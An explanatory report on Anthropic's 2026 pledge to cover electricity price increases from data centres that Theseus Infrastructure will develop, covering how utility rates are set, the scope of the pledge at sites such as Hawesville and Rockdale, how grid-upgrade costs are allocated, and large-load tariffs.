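# Anthropic's pledge to cover electricity price increases from Theseus Infrastructure data centres

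## The August 2026 announcement and how a household electricity bill is made up

Anthropic, a San Francisco company, develops the Claude family of AI models. It trains and runs them in data centres, buildings full of computer chips that draw power day and night. The biggest use as much electricity as a city. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that training a single leading model would soon take gigawatts of power, and that the US AI industry would need at least 50 gigawatts within several years. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. New users of that size can raise the price everyone else on the grid pays.

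On 10 August 2026 Anthropic promised to bear that cost for the data centres that Theseus Infrastructure will develop and lease to it. Anthropic announced Theseus that day with Macquarie Asset Management, part of the Australian financial group Macquarie, and GIC, which invests Singapore's foreign reserves. The partners wrote in their joint press release (Macquarie, 2026) that Anthropic "will cover electricity price increases that consumers otherwise may face from these sites". They added that this was in line with commitments Anthropic had announced earlier in the year, meaning the terms it published on 11 February. The release has nothing else about electricity prices.

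Only Anthropic made the pledge. Macquarie and GIC put their names to the release and will own the buildings, but they did not promise to pay towards other people's electricity.

Anthropic's pledge covers only electricity price increases that come "from these sites", not residents' whole bills. The word "otherwise" implies a comparison between what consumers would pay with the data centre running and what they would have paid without it. The second figure can't be measured, so someone has to estimate it. Economists call such an estimate a counterfactual.

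The part of Anthropic's February commitments that matters to other customers is its offer to pay for grid upgrades (the new lines and substations that a large user needs), so that the cost would not spread to their bills. Plautz (2026), in *Anthropic pledges to cover data center electricity costs*, described this offer for E&E News, but first wrote that the company would "cover the full cost of the electricity used by its data centers". That wording understates the promise, because a data centre is billed for its own electricity like any other customer, and paying that bill does not help anyone else.

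Bloomberg's story on the August announcement, which ran in India as Business Standard's *Anthropic, Macquarie and GIC form partnership to build AI data centres* (2026), correctly reported that Anthropic would cover any rise in consumer electricity prices from the facilities. The Next Web's *Anthropic is getting a fleet of data centres* also correctly described a commitment to cover price increases that communities near the sites might otherwise face. Anthropic seems to have kept to that wording since. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), an industry newsletter's account of the company's October filing for a stock market listing, described a public commitment to cover price increases that Anthropic's data centres cause, including the cost of grid infrastructure.

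### Who owns Theseus, and where it will build

Funds managed by Macquarie will own Theseus jointly with GIC, and together they will provide most of the equity for each project, meaning the money that isn't borrowed. Anthropic will use the sites' power but won't own the sites. It will be the anchor tenant, the main occupant whose long lease makes a building possible to finance. Anthropic rents most of its capacity in similar ways. Global Data Center Hub reported that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and that by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun.

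The partners said they would focus on the United States first, which allows for sites elsewhere later. They gave no locations and no financial or megawatt figures, and did not say when the first building would open. As of 6 December 2026, no Theseus site was publicly known.

Axios' *Anthropic considers Texas data center expansion* (2026), published on 26 August, links Anthropic to three other large projects in Central Texas. Anthropic was in talks over a 2,842-acre campus near Cedar Creek with its own 710-megawatt gas plant. It had signed a $9.1 billion lease at a former aluminium smelter in Rockdale, and further leases near Waco for a campus paired with a 1.6-gigawatt gas plant. Axios did not connect any of the three with Theseus, so they are a poor guide to where the August pledge will apply.

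Until Theseus names a site, nobody outside the partnership can estimate how much the pledge will cost. The location determines which utility serves the data centre, which customers share the grid with it, and how those customers' prices are set, which varies considerably by state.

### What a household pays for

US households buy electricity by the kilowatt-hour (kWh), the amount that a 1,000-watt heater uses in an hour. The price of each kilowatt-hour has several costs inside it:

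- Energy is the cost of generating the power, much of it fuel.
- Capacity is the cost of having enough power plants ready for the hours of highest demand, whether or not they run the rest of the time.
- Transmission is the high-voltage network that carries power over long distances.
- Distribution is the local network of poles, wires, transformers and meters.

The bill also includes taxes and fees. The sample bill below is for a household that uses 1,000 kWh in a month and pays 19.7 cents per kWh, the average price in US cities in July 2026 according to *Average Price* (2026), a Bureau of Labor Statistics series in FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database. The split between the parts is illustrative and uses round numbers, since real shares vary widely between utilities.

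| Part of the bill | Cents per kWh | Monthly charge |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 8.0 | $80 |
| Capacity | 1.5 | $15 |
| Transmission | 2.2 | $22 |
| Distribution | 6.0 | $60 |
| Taxes and fees | 2.0 | $20 |
| Total | 19.7 | $197 |

Few household bills show all these lines. Many utilities print one charge for "supply", which combines energy and capacity, and another for "delivery", which combines transmission and distribution. Most also collect part of the money through a fixed monthly fee, which customers owe even if they use no power.

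Suppose a Theseus site raised the price of power for this household by 0.4 cents per kWh. The bill would go from $197 to $201, and the pledge would apply to the extra $4. Anthropic would owe the whole $201 if it had promised to pay residents' bills outright. A promise to pay only for its own electricity would leave the household paying the extra $4.

A bill can also rise when the price does not, because the household uses more electricity. If the same household had used 100 kWh more in a hot month, it would have owed another $19.70, which the pledge would not cover. Differences in use also mean that regions with very different prices can have similar bills. The US Energy Information Administration's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecast that households in the Pacific states would use 660 kWh a month in the summer of 2026 at 26.25 cents per kWh, for an average bill of $173. In another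 region, the forecast price was only 15.27 cents, but households were expected to use 1,153 kWh, for an average bill of $176.

### Who sets the price

A utility is a company or public body that delivers electricity to customers in a given area. It usually has a monopoly on the local wires because building a second set of poles and wires would be wasteful. To keep utilities from overcharging, each state has a commission, often called a public utility commission or public service commission, that decides what investor-owned utilities may charge. A council or an elected board usually sets prices for city-owned utilities and cooperatives.

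The commission does this in a proceeding called a rate case. The utility opens its books and asks for a yearly sum, the revenue requirement, which has a standard formula:

revenue requirement = running costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed rate of return × value of the utility's equipment)

The last term is the return paid to the utility's investors and lenders. A utility with $4 billion of equipment and an allowed return of 7% may collect $280 million a year on top of its other costs. New equipment therefore raises the total that customers owe, provided the commission accepts that the spending was prudent. Consumer advocates and large industrial customers usually join the case to argue for a lower total.

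Commissions then sort customers into rate classes, typically households, small businesses, large businesses and heavy industry, and give each class a share of the revenue requirement. They consider how much energy a class uses, how much it adds to demand at the busiest hours and how many customers it has. A class's price per kilowatt-hour is roughly its share divided by the electricity it is expected to use. Big users tend to pay less per kilowatt-hour, partly because many of them take power at high voltage and need little of the local network. GlobalPetrolPrices' *USA electricity prices*, a commercial compilation, lists September 2025 prices of 20.1 cents per kilowatt-hour for households and 15.4 cents for businesses.

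These shares are a matter of judgement, and experts for different classes regularly reach different answers. Small changes in the shares affect household bills. If a commission moved $20 million of yearly costs from heavy industry to a household class that uses 4 billion kWh a year, households would pay half a cent more per kWh, or $5 a month on the sample bill, even though the utility's spending had not risen. A data centre is a very large customer, so its class and the share of costs that class carries matter to everyone else.

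The commission's control over the bill varies by state. According to EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026), retail charges are based primarily on rates that state regulators approve, but a number of states let competing suppliers sell electricity at a market price.

In the traditional arrangement, which Georgia and much of the South-East still have, one regulated utility owns both the power plants and the wires, so every part of the sample bill goes through the commission. The utility adds the cost of a new plant to its revenue requirement, much as it does with a new substation, and passes on changes in fuel costs through a separate adjustment that the commission reviews. Households cannot choose their supplier, and their rates change only when the commission decides a case or an adjustment.

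In other states, including Texas, Pennsylvania and Ohio, the local utility still runs the wires at regulated rates, but separate companies own most of the power plants and sell their output in a wholesale market. In most of Texas, households choose a retail company that buys power in that market and resells it. In Pennsylvania and Ohio, households that don't choose a supplier get a default supply, which the utility typically buys through auctions. The energy part of the bill therefore follows a market price that no state commission sets. The capacity part of the bill depends on the region. Pennsylvania and Ohio belong to a grid with a capacity market, an auction that pays power plants to be available in a future year. Texas has no such auction, so its power plants have to recover their costs mainly from energy sales.

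This difference affects how easily anyone can work out what Anthropic owes. Where one utility owns everything, a data centre's effect on prices should mostly pass through that utility's rate cases, which leave a public record of costs. Where a wholesale market sets the price, part of the effect can reach households far from the data centre, because the market may cover several states and dozens of utilities. Their bills will show a higher supply charge but not who caused it.

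### How far prices have risen

The 19.7 cents in the sample bill is a reasonable measure of what city households paid in the summer of 2026. The FRED figure for July 2025 was 18.9 cents. According to its notes, however, the series should not be used to track changes over time, and EIA's figures suit that purpose better. EIA calculates average prices by dividing utilities' and suppliers' revenue by the kilowatt-hours they sell, so its averages include fixed monthly fees.

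On that measure, the average US household paid about 13.2 cents per kWh in 2020. The price rose 28% in four years, from 14.06 cents in October 2021 to 17.98 cents in October 2025, according to EIA data in YCharts' *US Electric Utility Residential Retail Price* (2025). It tends to dip in winter, and in January 2026 it was 17.45 cents, 9.5% higher than a year earlier, according to YCharts' *US Average Retail Price of Electricity in the Residential Sector* (2026), which also uses EIA data. That is about a third more than in 2020, while consumer prices in general rose by roughly a quarter, so most of the rise in electricity prices matched inflation and a smaller part exceeded it.

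Rate increases varied widely between states. An analysis of EIA figures for November 2025 by Utility Dive, a trade publication, found that rates had risen over the year in 46 states and the District of Columbia. The national increase was 6.8%, but rates rose 18.6% in Ohio, 20.3% in Pennsylvania and 25.9% in the District of Columbia.

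## Which price increases the pledge covers, and at which sites

The August pledge is a single sentence, so the details come from the February commitments. Anthropic opened those with a general promise to "cover electricity price increases that consumers face from our data centers". It said prices rise because grid upgrades cost money and because extra demand tightens the power market. It then made more specific commitments, some much firmer than others.

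| Subject | Anthropic's words | Kind of promise |
|---|---|---|
| Grid upgrades | "will pay for 100%" | Firm |
| New power plants | "will work to bring" them online | Effort |
| Demand-driven price effects | will work with others "to estimate and cover" them | Firm on one reading, effort on another |
| Curtailment | "We're investing in" it | Description of current work |
| Local investment | "committed to being a responsible neighbor" | General aim |

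Anthropic promised to pay, through higher monthly electricity charges, the full cost of grid upgrades "needed to interconnect our data centers", including any share that a utility would otherwise pass on to its other customers. That clearly covers a substation at the data centre's gate, but it may not cover a line 200 miles away that the region needs because a dozen large users have arrived, since none of them needed the line to connect.

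Anthropic said it would work to bring "net-new" power generation online to match its data centres' needs. "Net-new" presumably means generation from plants that would not otherwise have run, since buying an existing plant's output would leave less for everyone else. Anthropic set no date or quantity, and it promised only to work towards this goal, so it could try and fail without breaking the pledge.

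The promise on demand-driven price effects (the rise in the market price of power when a large user arrives) applies "where new generation isn't online". If a site draws 400 megawatts (MW) and Anthropic has brought 250 MW of new plants into service, the natural reading is that Anthropic owes the price effect of the missing 150 MW. But 250 MW of new supply doesn't always cancel out 250 MW of new demand. Solar panels produce nothing at night, and a plant on the far side of a congested line may do little for prices near the data centre. The general promise at the top of the text isn't limited in this way. Under that promise, Anthropic will cover the rise if a data centre raises prices.

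This clause is also ambiguous because a promise to "work with utilities and external experts to estimate and cover" an effect could commit Anthropic to covering it, or only to working towards covering it. For Theseus, the firmer reading seems right on both points, because the August release uses "will cover" and makes no exception for new plants. Anthropic could still argue that "in line with" the February commitments means their conditions apply too.

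The remaining clauses are too vague to measure. Anthropic did not specify how many hours or megawatts of curtailment (cutting a data centre's use of grid power when the grid is under strain) it would provide. It forecast that its current projects would create hundreds of permanent jobs and thousands of construction jobs, and it mentioned water-efficient cooling and work with local leaders, but it did not commit a specific sum of money to host communities.

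Anthropic does not seem to have revised these terms since, because the text on its website in late October 2026 still matched what news outlets reported in February. A shorter version in *Policy*, an overview of Anthropic's positions, covers price increases, transmission lines and substations "tied to our own data centers" and mentions a similar commitment in Australia. The February text is about American ratepayers, and DataCenterNews reported in May that Anthropic was still exploring how to extend the approach to other countries. The August sentence has no such limit, so as written it would apply to a Theseus site in any country.

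### Partner-developed sites and existing capacity

Anthropic's February commitments apply "directly" only where it works with partners to develop data centres for its own workloads, chiefly training and running Claude. Where it leases capacity from existing data centres, it says it is "exploring further ways to address our own workloads' effects on prices", which does not commit it to paying anyone.

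This distinction depends on whether the data centre already existed, not on who owns it or on the fact that Anthropic pays rent. The clearest examples of partner-developed sites are the ones Anthropic is building in Texas and New York with Fluidstack, a data centre company. Anthropic described them as "custom built" for its own use when it announced a $50 billion investment in US infrastructure. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025) called this the first major build-out Anthropic had taken on directly, rather than through cloud providers such as Amazon and Google.

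One reasonable argument for treating existing buildings differently is that a running data centre already draws power, so replacing one tenant with another adds little demand. The argument is weaker if the landlord then builds a second data centre for the customers it displaced. Anthropic's demand would still have raised prices, but at a site where Anthropic has no lease and has made no promise.

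Theseus belongs with the partner-developed sites. According to Macquarie, the parties will "work together to identify and develop new sites", and each facility will be "purpose-built to support Anthropic's growing capacity needs". The sites therefore meet both parts of the February test, joint development and Anthropic's own workloads. The Next Web placed Theseus "between the two categories" because the sites are leased but purpose-built, and concluded that the stronger commitment applies. That conclusion is right, but the sites don't really fall between the categories, since the February text treats leases differently only when the data centre already exists. Theseus would be covered anyway, because Anthropic promised in the August release to cover price increases from "these sites".

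### TeraWulf's campus in Kentucky

Anthropic's other leases are less clear-cut. The closest to Theseus is a campus in Hawesville, Kentucky, which the data centre developer TeraWulf will build, own and operate. Data Center Frontier's *TeraWulf’s $19B Anthropic Lease Puts Its Brownfield AI Strategy to the Test* reports that the lease covers about 401 MW of computing equipment for 20 years, with two five-year renewal options. The first part should open in the second half of 2027. w.media's *Anthropic signs 20-year lease for AI data center campus developed by TeraWulf* (2026) also calls the campus "purpose-built".

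The February commitments should apply directly to this site, because the project is close enough to joint development. The site is hard to call existing capacity, since the aluminium smelter that used to occupy it left behind a substation and five transmission lines but no data centre. TeraWulf bought the site in February 2026 and signed a power contract in March, but did not announce the lease until July, whereas the Theseus partners intend to choose sites together. That counts against treating the project as joint development, but Anthropic is putting in most of the money. In an energy plan for Kentucky's state government, TeraWulf (2026) put its own spending on buildings and site infrastructure at $3.5 billion to $4 billion, and Anthropic's spending on computing equipment at about $10 billion.

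TeraWulf's plan did not mention those commitments and relied on the power contract to protect other customers. Under that contract, a TeraWulf subsidiary called Justified DataPower may draw up to 482 MW, enough to run the whole site. Big Rivers, a cooperative that supplies power to local cooperatives, will buy the electricity in the wholesale market run by MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States. The subsidiary will repay that cost dollar for dollar. It must also deposit the estimated cost of any new grid equipment in advance and settle the difference once the actual cost is known. It will pay more than $16 million a year in extra charges to Big Rivers and the local cooperative, and more than $10 million a year for transmission.

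The Kentucky Public Service Commission approved the contract on 21 August, and any amendment will also need its approval (docket for *Electronic Tariff Filing of Big Rivers Electric Corporation*, 2026). Niemeyer (2026) reports in *State utility regulator approves contract for hyperscale data center in Hancock County* that the commission found the contract had "adequate protections" for ratepayers.

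TeraWulf's contract already gives Hawesville ratepayers most of what Anthropic's grid-upgrade promise would. It does not cover regional transmission costs, which a lawyer with an environmental group warned could fall on ratepayers, as Niemeyer reported. It also does not protect other buyers in the MISO market from higher prices. TeraWulf's subsidiary will pay the market rate for its own power, but its 482 MW of new demand can raise that rate for everyone else. Big Rivers' own members may feel little of this increase because the cooperative has its own power plants to serve them. Customers of other utilities that buy more of their power in the market have only Anthropic's promise to protect them.

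### Riot's campus in Texas

Riot Platforms (2026), a bitcoin-mining company that is moving into data centres, announced on the same day as the Theseus announcement that it had leased 191 MW at its Rockdale campus to a "leading frontier AI lab". The lease runs for 20 years, to June 2048. Riot did not name the lab, but Bloomberg identified it as Anthropic, according to The Block's *Riot Platforms stock jumps 25% after-hours on $9.1 billion AI deal* (2026). Riot's announcement includes no promise about other customers' electricity bills.

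Rockdale is harder to classify than Hawesville because a bitcoin mine is a hall full of computers, so in a sense the campus is already a data centre. The Next Web's *Anthropic signs a $9.1bn, 20-year cloud deal with bitcoin miner Riot Platforms* described Riot as converting it from crypto mining to rented computing for AI. Riot began by retrofitting an existing building for its first tenant, the chip company AMD, according to Stocktwits' *Riot Signs AMD Data Center Lease, Funds Texas Expansion With Bitcoin Sale*. But Riot called Anthropic's space "build-to-suit", meaning that the landlord builds to the tenant's requirements, and expects to deliver the first half in December 2027.

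On balance, that makes it a partner-developed site, though Anthropic could argue that it is only leasing part of an existing campus. The classification matters mainly for demand-driven price effects. Riot plans to use a grid connection already approved and in place, so there may be few upgrades for Anthropic to pay for.

### Rented computing

Colossus 1, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, is the clearest example of existing capacity. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all of its computing capacity, more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 MW (Ji, *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*). The building originally served Elon Musk's own AI work, according to Aruba Today's *Anthropic taps SpaceX data center in bid to meet AI demand*. Anthropic repeated its pledge on electricity prices when it announced the deal, but the February terms don't cover Colossus 1, even though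 Anthropic is the only user and takes more power there than it will at Rockdale.

Computing capacity that Anthropic buys from cloud companies mostly falls outside the pledge too. The provider runs the site and deals with the utility, and customers usually share buildings, so Anthropic's share of a building's power can change from hour to hour. If a cloud company built a new campus mainly for Anthropic, the February wording about working with partners would arguably cover it, but the phrase "our own data centers" on the policy page would suggest the opposite. Anthropic could settle such cases by publishing a list of the sites it considers covered.

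### What the terms leave open

Even at a site that is clearly covered, the amount Anthropic owes depends on words that it hasn't defined.

"Consumers" might mean only households, or businesses too. Elsewhere in the February text Anthropic wrote of "ratepayers", which normally includes businesses, so the wider meaning has some support. A White House draft agreement that Plautz described in February was more specific. It would have had companies set up rates that did not raise "nearby residential electricity prices", which covers only households near the site.

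Anthropic's promise depends on what caused the price increase, not on how far away the customer lives, and it doesn't include the word "nearby". That distinction could matter more than anything else in the wording. The table below assumes that a data centre raises the price of power by 0.02 cents per kWh, which would add 20 cents to the sample household's monthly bill. The sales figures are invented but realistic.

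| Customers included | Yearly electricity use | Yearly sum owed |
|---|---|---|
| Households of the local utility | 4 billion kWh | $0.8 million |
| All customers of the local utility | 10 billion kWh | $2 million |
| All customers in the regional market | 600 billion kWh | $120 million |

The effect on prices would be uneven, and usually larger near the site. But a price rise too small for any household to notice can still add up to a large sum across a region, and Anthropic has not said whether it would cover that sum.

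Anthropic also did not say how long it would pay. The lease is the obvious limit, but grid equipment can outlast a lease by decades. Suppose a utility spends $60 million on a line and recovers the cost evenly over 40 years through the data centre's monthly charges. If Anthropic left after 20 years, $30 million would still be outstanding. In Hawesville the deposit deals with that risk, but the power contract has an initial term of 15 years, with five-year extensions, while the lease runs for 20. It is also unclear when the payments would start, because a capacity market sets prices for future years and a data centre can affect them before it opens.

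The price increase attributed to the new campus also depends on the counterfactual. The Hawesville smelter drew about 480 MW for some forty years before it closed in 2022. The campus adds almost no demand compared with the smelter's last years, but up to 482 MW compared with the empty site. Anthropic might also say that TeraWulf would have found another tenant, so its arrival changed nothing. Anthropic could make that argument at almost any desirable site, so the pledge is only worth something if the comparison is with no data centre at all.

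The AI computers at Rockdale replace bitcoin mining machines, which can switch off when power is scarce. Riot Platforms earned about $10 million in credits in the second quarter of 2026 for pausing its machines under programmes run by the Texas grid operator. If the AI computers run around the clock, demand could rise when power is scarcest, even though the grid connection is no larger.

If a Theseus site had a second tenant, it is unclear whether the pledge would cover price increases caused by that tenant's demand. Anthropic will be the "anchor tenant" at Theseus sites, which leaves room for others, although the partners describe the buildings as dedicated to its needs. At Rockdale, AMD has leased 50 MW, which leaves Anthropic with about 79% of the leased capacity. If the two tenants together added $10 million a year to other people's bills, Anthropic's share would be about $7.9 million.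 The February text refers to Anthropic's "own workloads", which suggests it would pay only that share. For Theseus, though, Anthropic promised to cover increases "from these sites", which on a plain reading means the whole $10 million.

Anthropic may not be the utility's customer. It said it would pay for grid upgrades through "our monthly electricity charges", but in Hawesville those charges will go to TeraWulf's subsidiary. Theseus will operate its own buildings, so it may well hold the utility accounts too. This need not leave other customers paying for grid upgrades, because the utility can bill Theseus, and Theseus can recover the money from Anthropic under the lease. But demand-driven price effects reach other customers through the market and do not normally appear on the data centre's bill. Unless a contract adds a charge for them, the utility has nothing to collect from Theseus, and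 Anthropic would have to make a separate payment.

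## The cost of connecting a data centre to the grid

A large data centre usually needs its own substation and a short high-voltage line to the existing network. This equipment serves nobody else, and utilities have traditionally billed the data centre for it. The data centre can also overload lines and transformers it shares with other customers. Replacing those with larger ones is a network upgrade, and utilities usually spread its cost over all ratepayers, on the theory that everyone benefits from a stronger network.

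*Extracting Profits from the Public*, a Harvard Law School paper (Martin and Peskoe, 2025), describes a contract approved in December 2024 by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate power lines and wholesale markets. The data centre pays immediately for the equipment that links it to the network, while the utility, AES, plans to recover the cost of upgrading existing lines from all its customers. At a site like that, Anthropic's promise to pay for grid upgrades would matter mainly for the existing lines, because Anthropic or its landlord would have to pay for the link anyway.

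### How a utility recovers the cost

A utility recovers the cost of a new line from customers over decades, through its revenue requirement. Each year customers pay part of the original cost (depreciation), plus a return on the part they haven't yet paid off.

Suppose a utility recovers the cost of a $300 million network upgrade over 30 years, with an allowed return of 7%. These numbers are assumed but plausible for a large site. In the first year, customers owe $36 million, made up of $10 million for depreciation, $21 million for the return and perhaps $5 million for taxes and maintenance. The annual return shrinks as customers pay off the upgrade, but over 30 years it still totals about $325 million, more than the upgrade cost to build.

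Utilities therefore earn more when they finance an upgrade themselves than when the data centre pays for it upfront. FirstEnergy's chief executive, Brian Tierney, agreed that large users should pay for their network improvements, but said that "the utility should be earning on their invested capital", Utility Dive reported. Anthropic's promise to pay through higher monthly charges fits that preference, since the utility would still own the line and collect the return.

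The regulator decides how to divide the $36 million. Suppose the data centre uses 10% of the utility's electricity and the regulator splits the cost by use. The data centre then pays $3.6 million a year, and the other customers pay $32.4 million for an upgrade they didn't need. If those customers use 9 billion kWh a year, the upgrade adds 0.36 cents to the price of each kWh, or $3.60 a month to the sample household's bill. Under the pledge, Anthropic would pay the whole $36 million.

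Actual cost allocations are more complicated, partly because federal and state regulators each oversee part of the process. PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, divides the cost of regional lines among its member utilities under a FERC-approved formula. Each state's commission then divides its utilities' shares among households, businesses and industry.

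In December 2023 PJM approved about $5 billion of new transmission, citing power plant retirements and unprecedented growth in data centres, mostly in Virginia. It allocated half the cost by each utility's share of regional demand and half by a computer simulation of who would benefit. Maryland's utilities were charged $551 million, according to a presentation by Martin and Peskoe. Maryland's own formulas assign households 53% of transmission costs at the utility Pepco and 78% at Baltimore Gas & Electric, so households there are helping to pay for lines needed partly because of data centres in Virginia.

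Other customers who help pay for grid upgrades also benefit from them, because new lines can make the whole network more reliable and give utilities access to cheaper power. Some upgrades also replace ageing equipment that was already due for replacement. About 70% of US transmission lines are at least 25 years old, according to a Columbia University study described in T&D World's *Load growth is only one piece of the electricity price puzzle*. If a utility would have replaced a line in five years anyway, the data centre has only brought the expense forward. Anthropic's promise to pay 100% of the upgrade cost could then be generous to other customers, but it would also give utilities a reason to label ordinary replacements as data centre upgrades.

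### If the data centre closes early

Suppose the site in the example closes after eight years. Customers have paid off $80 million of the line, and $220 million remains. Regulators call the remaining $220 million a stranded cost, because the customer who made the spending necessary has gone.

If the commission judged the line a prudent investment when the utility built it, the utility can normally keep recovering the cost from its remaining customers. In the ninth year that would be about $30 million: $10 million of depreciation, $15.4 million of return and the same $5 million for taxes and maintenance. The commission could make the utility's shareholders bear some of the cost, but Martin and Peskoe point out that rate regulation generally protects investors from ordinary business risks of this kind.

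Another company might well take over the site, because a building with a large grid connection is valuable while AI companies are short of power. A takeover is less likely if demand for AI computing falls, and many data centres could then close at once.

Anthropic's promise to pay through monthly electricity charges works only while somebody is paying the site's electricity bill. If those payments stop, the remaining $220 million would probably fall on other ratepayers unless a contract makes Anthropic or Theseus responsible for it. One could argue that Anthropic should still cover this cost because the data centre caused the resulting price increase. An upfront payment would avoid the problem, as would security large enough to pay off the balance.

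### Evidence that other customers are paying

Martin and Peskoe reviewed nearly 50 state proceedings on data centres' electricity rates, 40 of which concerned special contracts, in which a utility negotiates a price with a single customer. Commissions often approved these contracts in short orders with little analysis. Few outsiders took part, and commissions usually let utilities keep the terms secret. When a contract price is below the cost of serving the customer, the utility can try to recover the difference from its other customers in its next rate case.

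The paper's clearest example of a utility planning to shift costs onto other customers involves Duke Energy, which offered a $325 million discount to a non-profit utility that bought its power. Internal documents made public in a lawsuit included a plan to shift the cost of the discount to Duke's other customers. The case shows that utilities have the motive and the means to do this, but the customer wasn't a data centre. The paper does not estimate the total cost that data centres have shifted to other ratepayers, which would be very hard to do because the contracts are secret.

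In July 2024, Virginia's largest utility applied to build $23 million of transmission equipment for a new data centre. The state commission's staff concluded that the project would probably not be needed without the data centre. Under the utility's existing rates, households would pay about half the cost and other existing customers would pay the rest.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Connection Costs*, published in September 2025, is the best attempt at a total. Mike Jacobs, an energy analyst at the advocacy group, searched the plans that utilities present to a PJM advisory committee for projects needed only to connect data centres, then traced those projects into PJM's regional plan. For 2024 he found 130 projects in seven states, costing $4.36 billion. Virginia had 60 of them, costing almost $2 billion, and Ohio had 37, costing $1.3 billion.

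Utilities described only six of the 130 projects as paid for by the customer. They added the costs of the other 124 to the general pool of transmission costs. Those costs reach a state rate case as part of a single total, so the commission cannot see which customer caused them.

These were also mostly connections rather than improvements to the wider network. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Data centers are already increasing your energy bills*, many cost between $25 million and $100 million and often included transformers on the data centre's own property. Utilities traditionally billed customers for their own equipment, but this practice seems to have broken down in PJM once data centres grew large enough to connect directly to high-voltage lines. The pledge could therefore matter even for the substation that connects a Theseus site in PJM to the grid.

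The $4.36 billion is the cost of building the equipment, not the amount added to one year's bills. If the utilities recovered it at the first-year rate of 12% in the example above, customers would owe about $520 million a year. Data centres would pay part of that as transmission customers. The total also leaves out data centres' contributions to the cost of the existing network, which can be large.

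### When a large user lowers other people's bills

Much of a utility's spending is fixed. Poles and transmission lines cost about the same whether they are busy or half idle, so a new customer who shares the cost can reduce what everyone else pays. According to EPRI, a utility-funded research institute, new demand lowers average prices if serving it costs less than the system's current average, and raises them if it costs more.

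The example can be extended to show this. Suppose the existing network costs $200 million a year, and other customers paid all of it before the data centre arrived. The outcome depends on how the utility charges the new customer:

| What the data centre pays for | Data centre pays per year | Others pay per year | Change for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of everything, including the upgrade | $23.6 million | $212.4 million | +$12.4 million |
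| The upgrade only | $36 million | $200 million | None |
| The upgrade and 10% of the existing network | $56 million | $180 million | −$20 million |

In the first row, other customers pay $32.4 million towards the upgrade but save $20 million because the data centre now pays a tenth of the existing network's cost. Their bills rise by $12.4 million overall. If the existing network cost more than $324 million a year, their bills would fall even with the upgrade's cost shared among all customers.

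Under its general promise to cover the price increase, Anthropic would add $12.4 million a year to its ordinary share, for a total of $36 million. Under its specific promise to pay for the whole upgrade through "increases" to its monthly charges, it would presumably pay $36 million on top of its share of the existing network, for a total of $56 million. The second reading of the pledge fits the February wording better and would lower other people's bills.

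Several recent studies conclude that data centres have already done so. *Large loads and data centers*, from the consultancy Energy and Environmental Economics (E3), modelled the Virginia utility Dominion in 2023. In its middle scenario, serving the growth in data centres cost Dominion about $704 million, while the allocation rules assigned data centres about $763 million of costs. The average customer saved $2 a month. Residential rates would have been higher without the data centres in 98% of the scenarios.

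National studies have reached similar conclusions. EPRI estimated that data centres modestly reduced average retail rates between 2015 and 2024, using a method designed to distinguish causation from correlation, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Have Data Centers Caused Electricity Rate Increases?*. Charles River Associates' *Retail rate trends in the US* (2026), which the utilities' trade body commissioned, concluded that, with one exception, data centres had not triggered rate increases.

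*Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a review funded by the Data Center Coalition, examined 11 studies and found no quantitative evidence that other customers had subsidised data centres in the past. It cited an earlier E3 analysis in which Amazon's data centres in four utility areas each brought in an average of $3.4 million more than they cost to serve. It also cited a Georgia Tech working paper that found a small rise in rates after the first data centre arrived in a county. The review acknowledged that such studies are few, that many rely on correlation, and that the risk of cost shifting is real.

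The studies' industry funding is a reason for some caution, but their dates matter more. They mostly measure bills up to 2024, when data centres were smaller and many could use spare grid capacity. A line that a utility planned in 2024 and finishes in 2027 can't have affected those bills. So it is quite possible that data centres lowered rates on average over the past decade and that the projects Jacobs found will raise them in the next one. Theseus will build in the newer conditions, so the older averages are a weak guide to its sites.

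### Large-load tariffs

State regulators have responded mainly with large-load tariffs, which set prices and contract terms for very large users. Beer and colleagues counted at least 38 that utilities had established since 2018, 30 of them in 2025 and 2026. One of the best known is the tariff of AEP Ohio, Ohio's largest utility. The state's utility commission, PUCO (2025), ordered the tariff in July 2025 after AEP Ohio, the commission's staff, the state's consumer advocate and others agreed on a settlement.

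AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* applies to new data centres and expansions of at least 25 megawatts. Its main terms are:

- The customer pays for up to 85% of the capacity it reserved, even if it uses less. A site that reserves 200 MW and uses 100 MW pays as though it had used 170 MW.
- The contract lasts eight years after a period of up to four years in which the site builds up to full use.
- The customer can leave early only after five years at full use, and must then pay three more years of minimum charges.
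- Unless it has a strong credit rating and plenty of cash, the customer must provide security worth half of all the minimum charges in the contract.
- If it cancels before the power comes on, or delays by more than a year, it repays everything AEP Ohio spent on the buildout.

The previous tariff set the minimum payment at 65%, according to the law firm Vorys. The security requirement could matter to Theseus, because a new company with no credit rating would probably have to put up the security itself or find a financially strong sponsor to sign the contract with it.

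Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed the settlement. They proposed an alternative that would have put more of the cost on households, according to the Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026).

The tariff soon reduced requests for power. Before it took effect, 50 customers had asked AEP Ohio for 30 gigawatts, about three times New York City's peak demand, as Tomich (2026) reported in *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*. Once they had to pay for a study, they asked for 13 gigawatts, and by February 2026 they had signed contracts for only 5.6, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association argued that the 30 gigawatts had been inflated, Evans wrote in *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working*. That may be true, since developers often ask several utilities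 for the same power. But a tariff that exposes inflated requests is still useful, because other customers could otherwise pay for lines that nobody needs.

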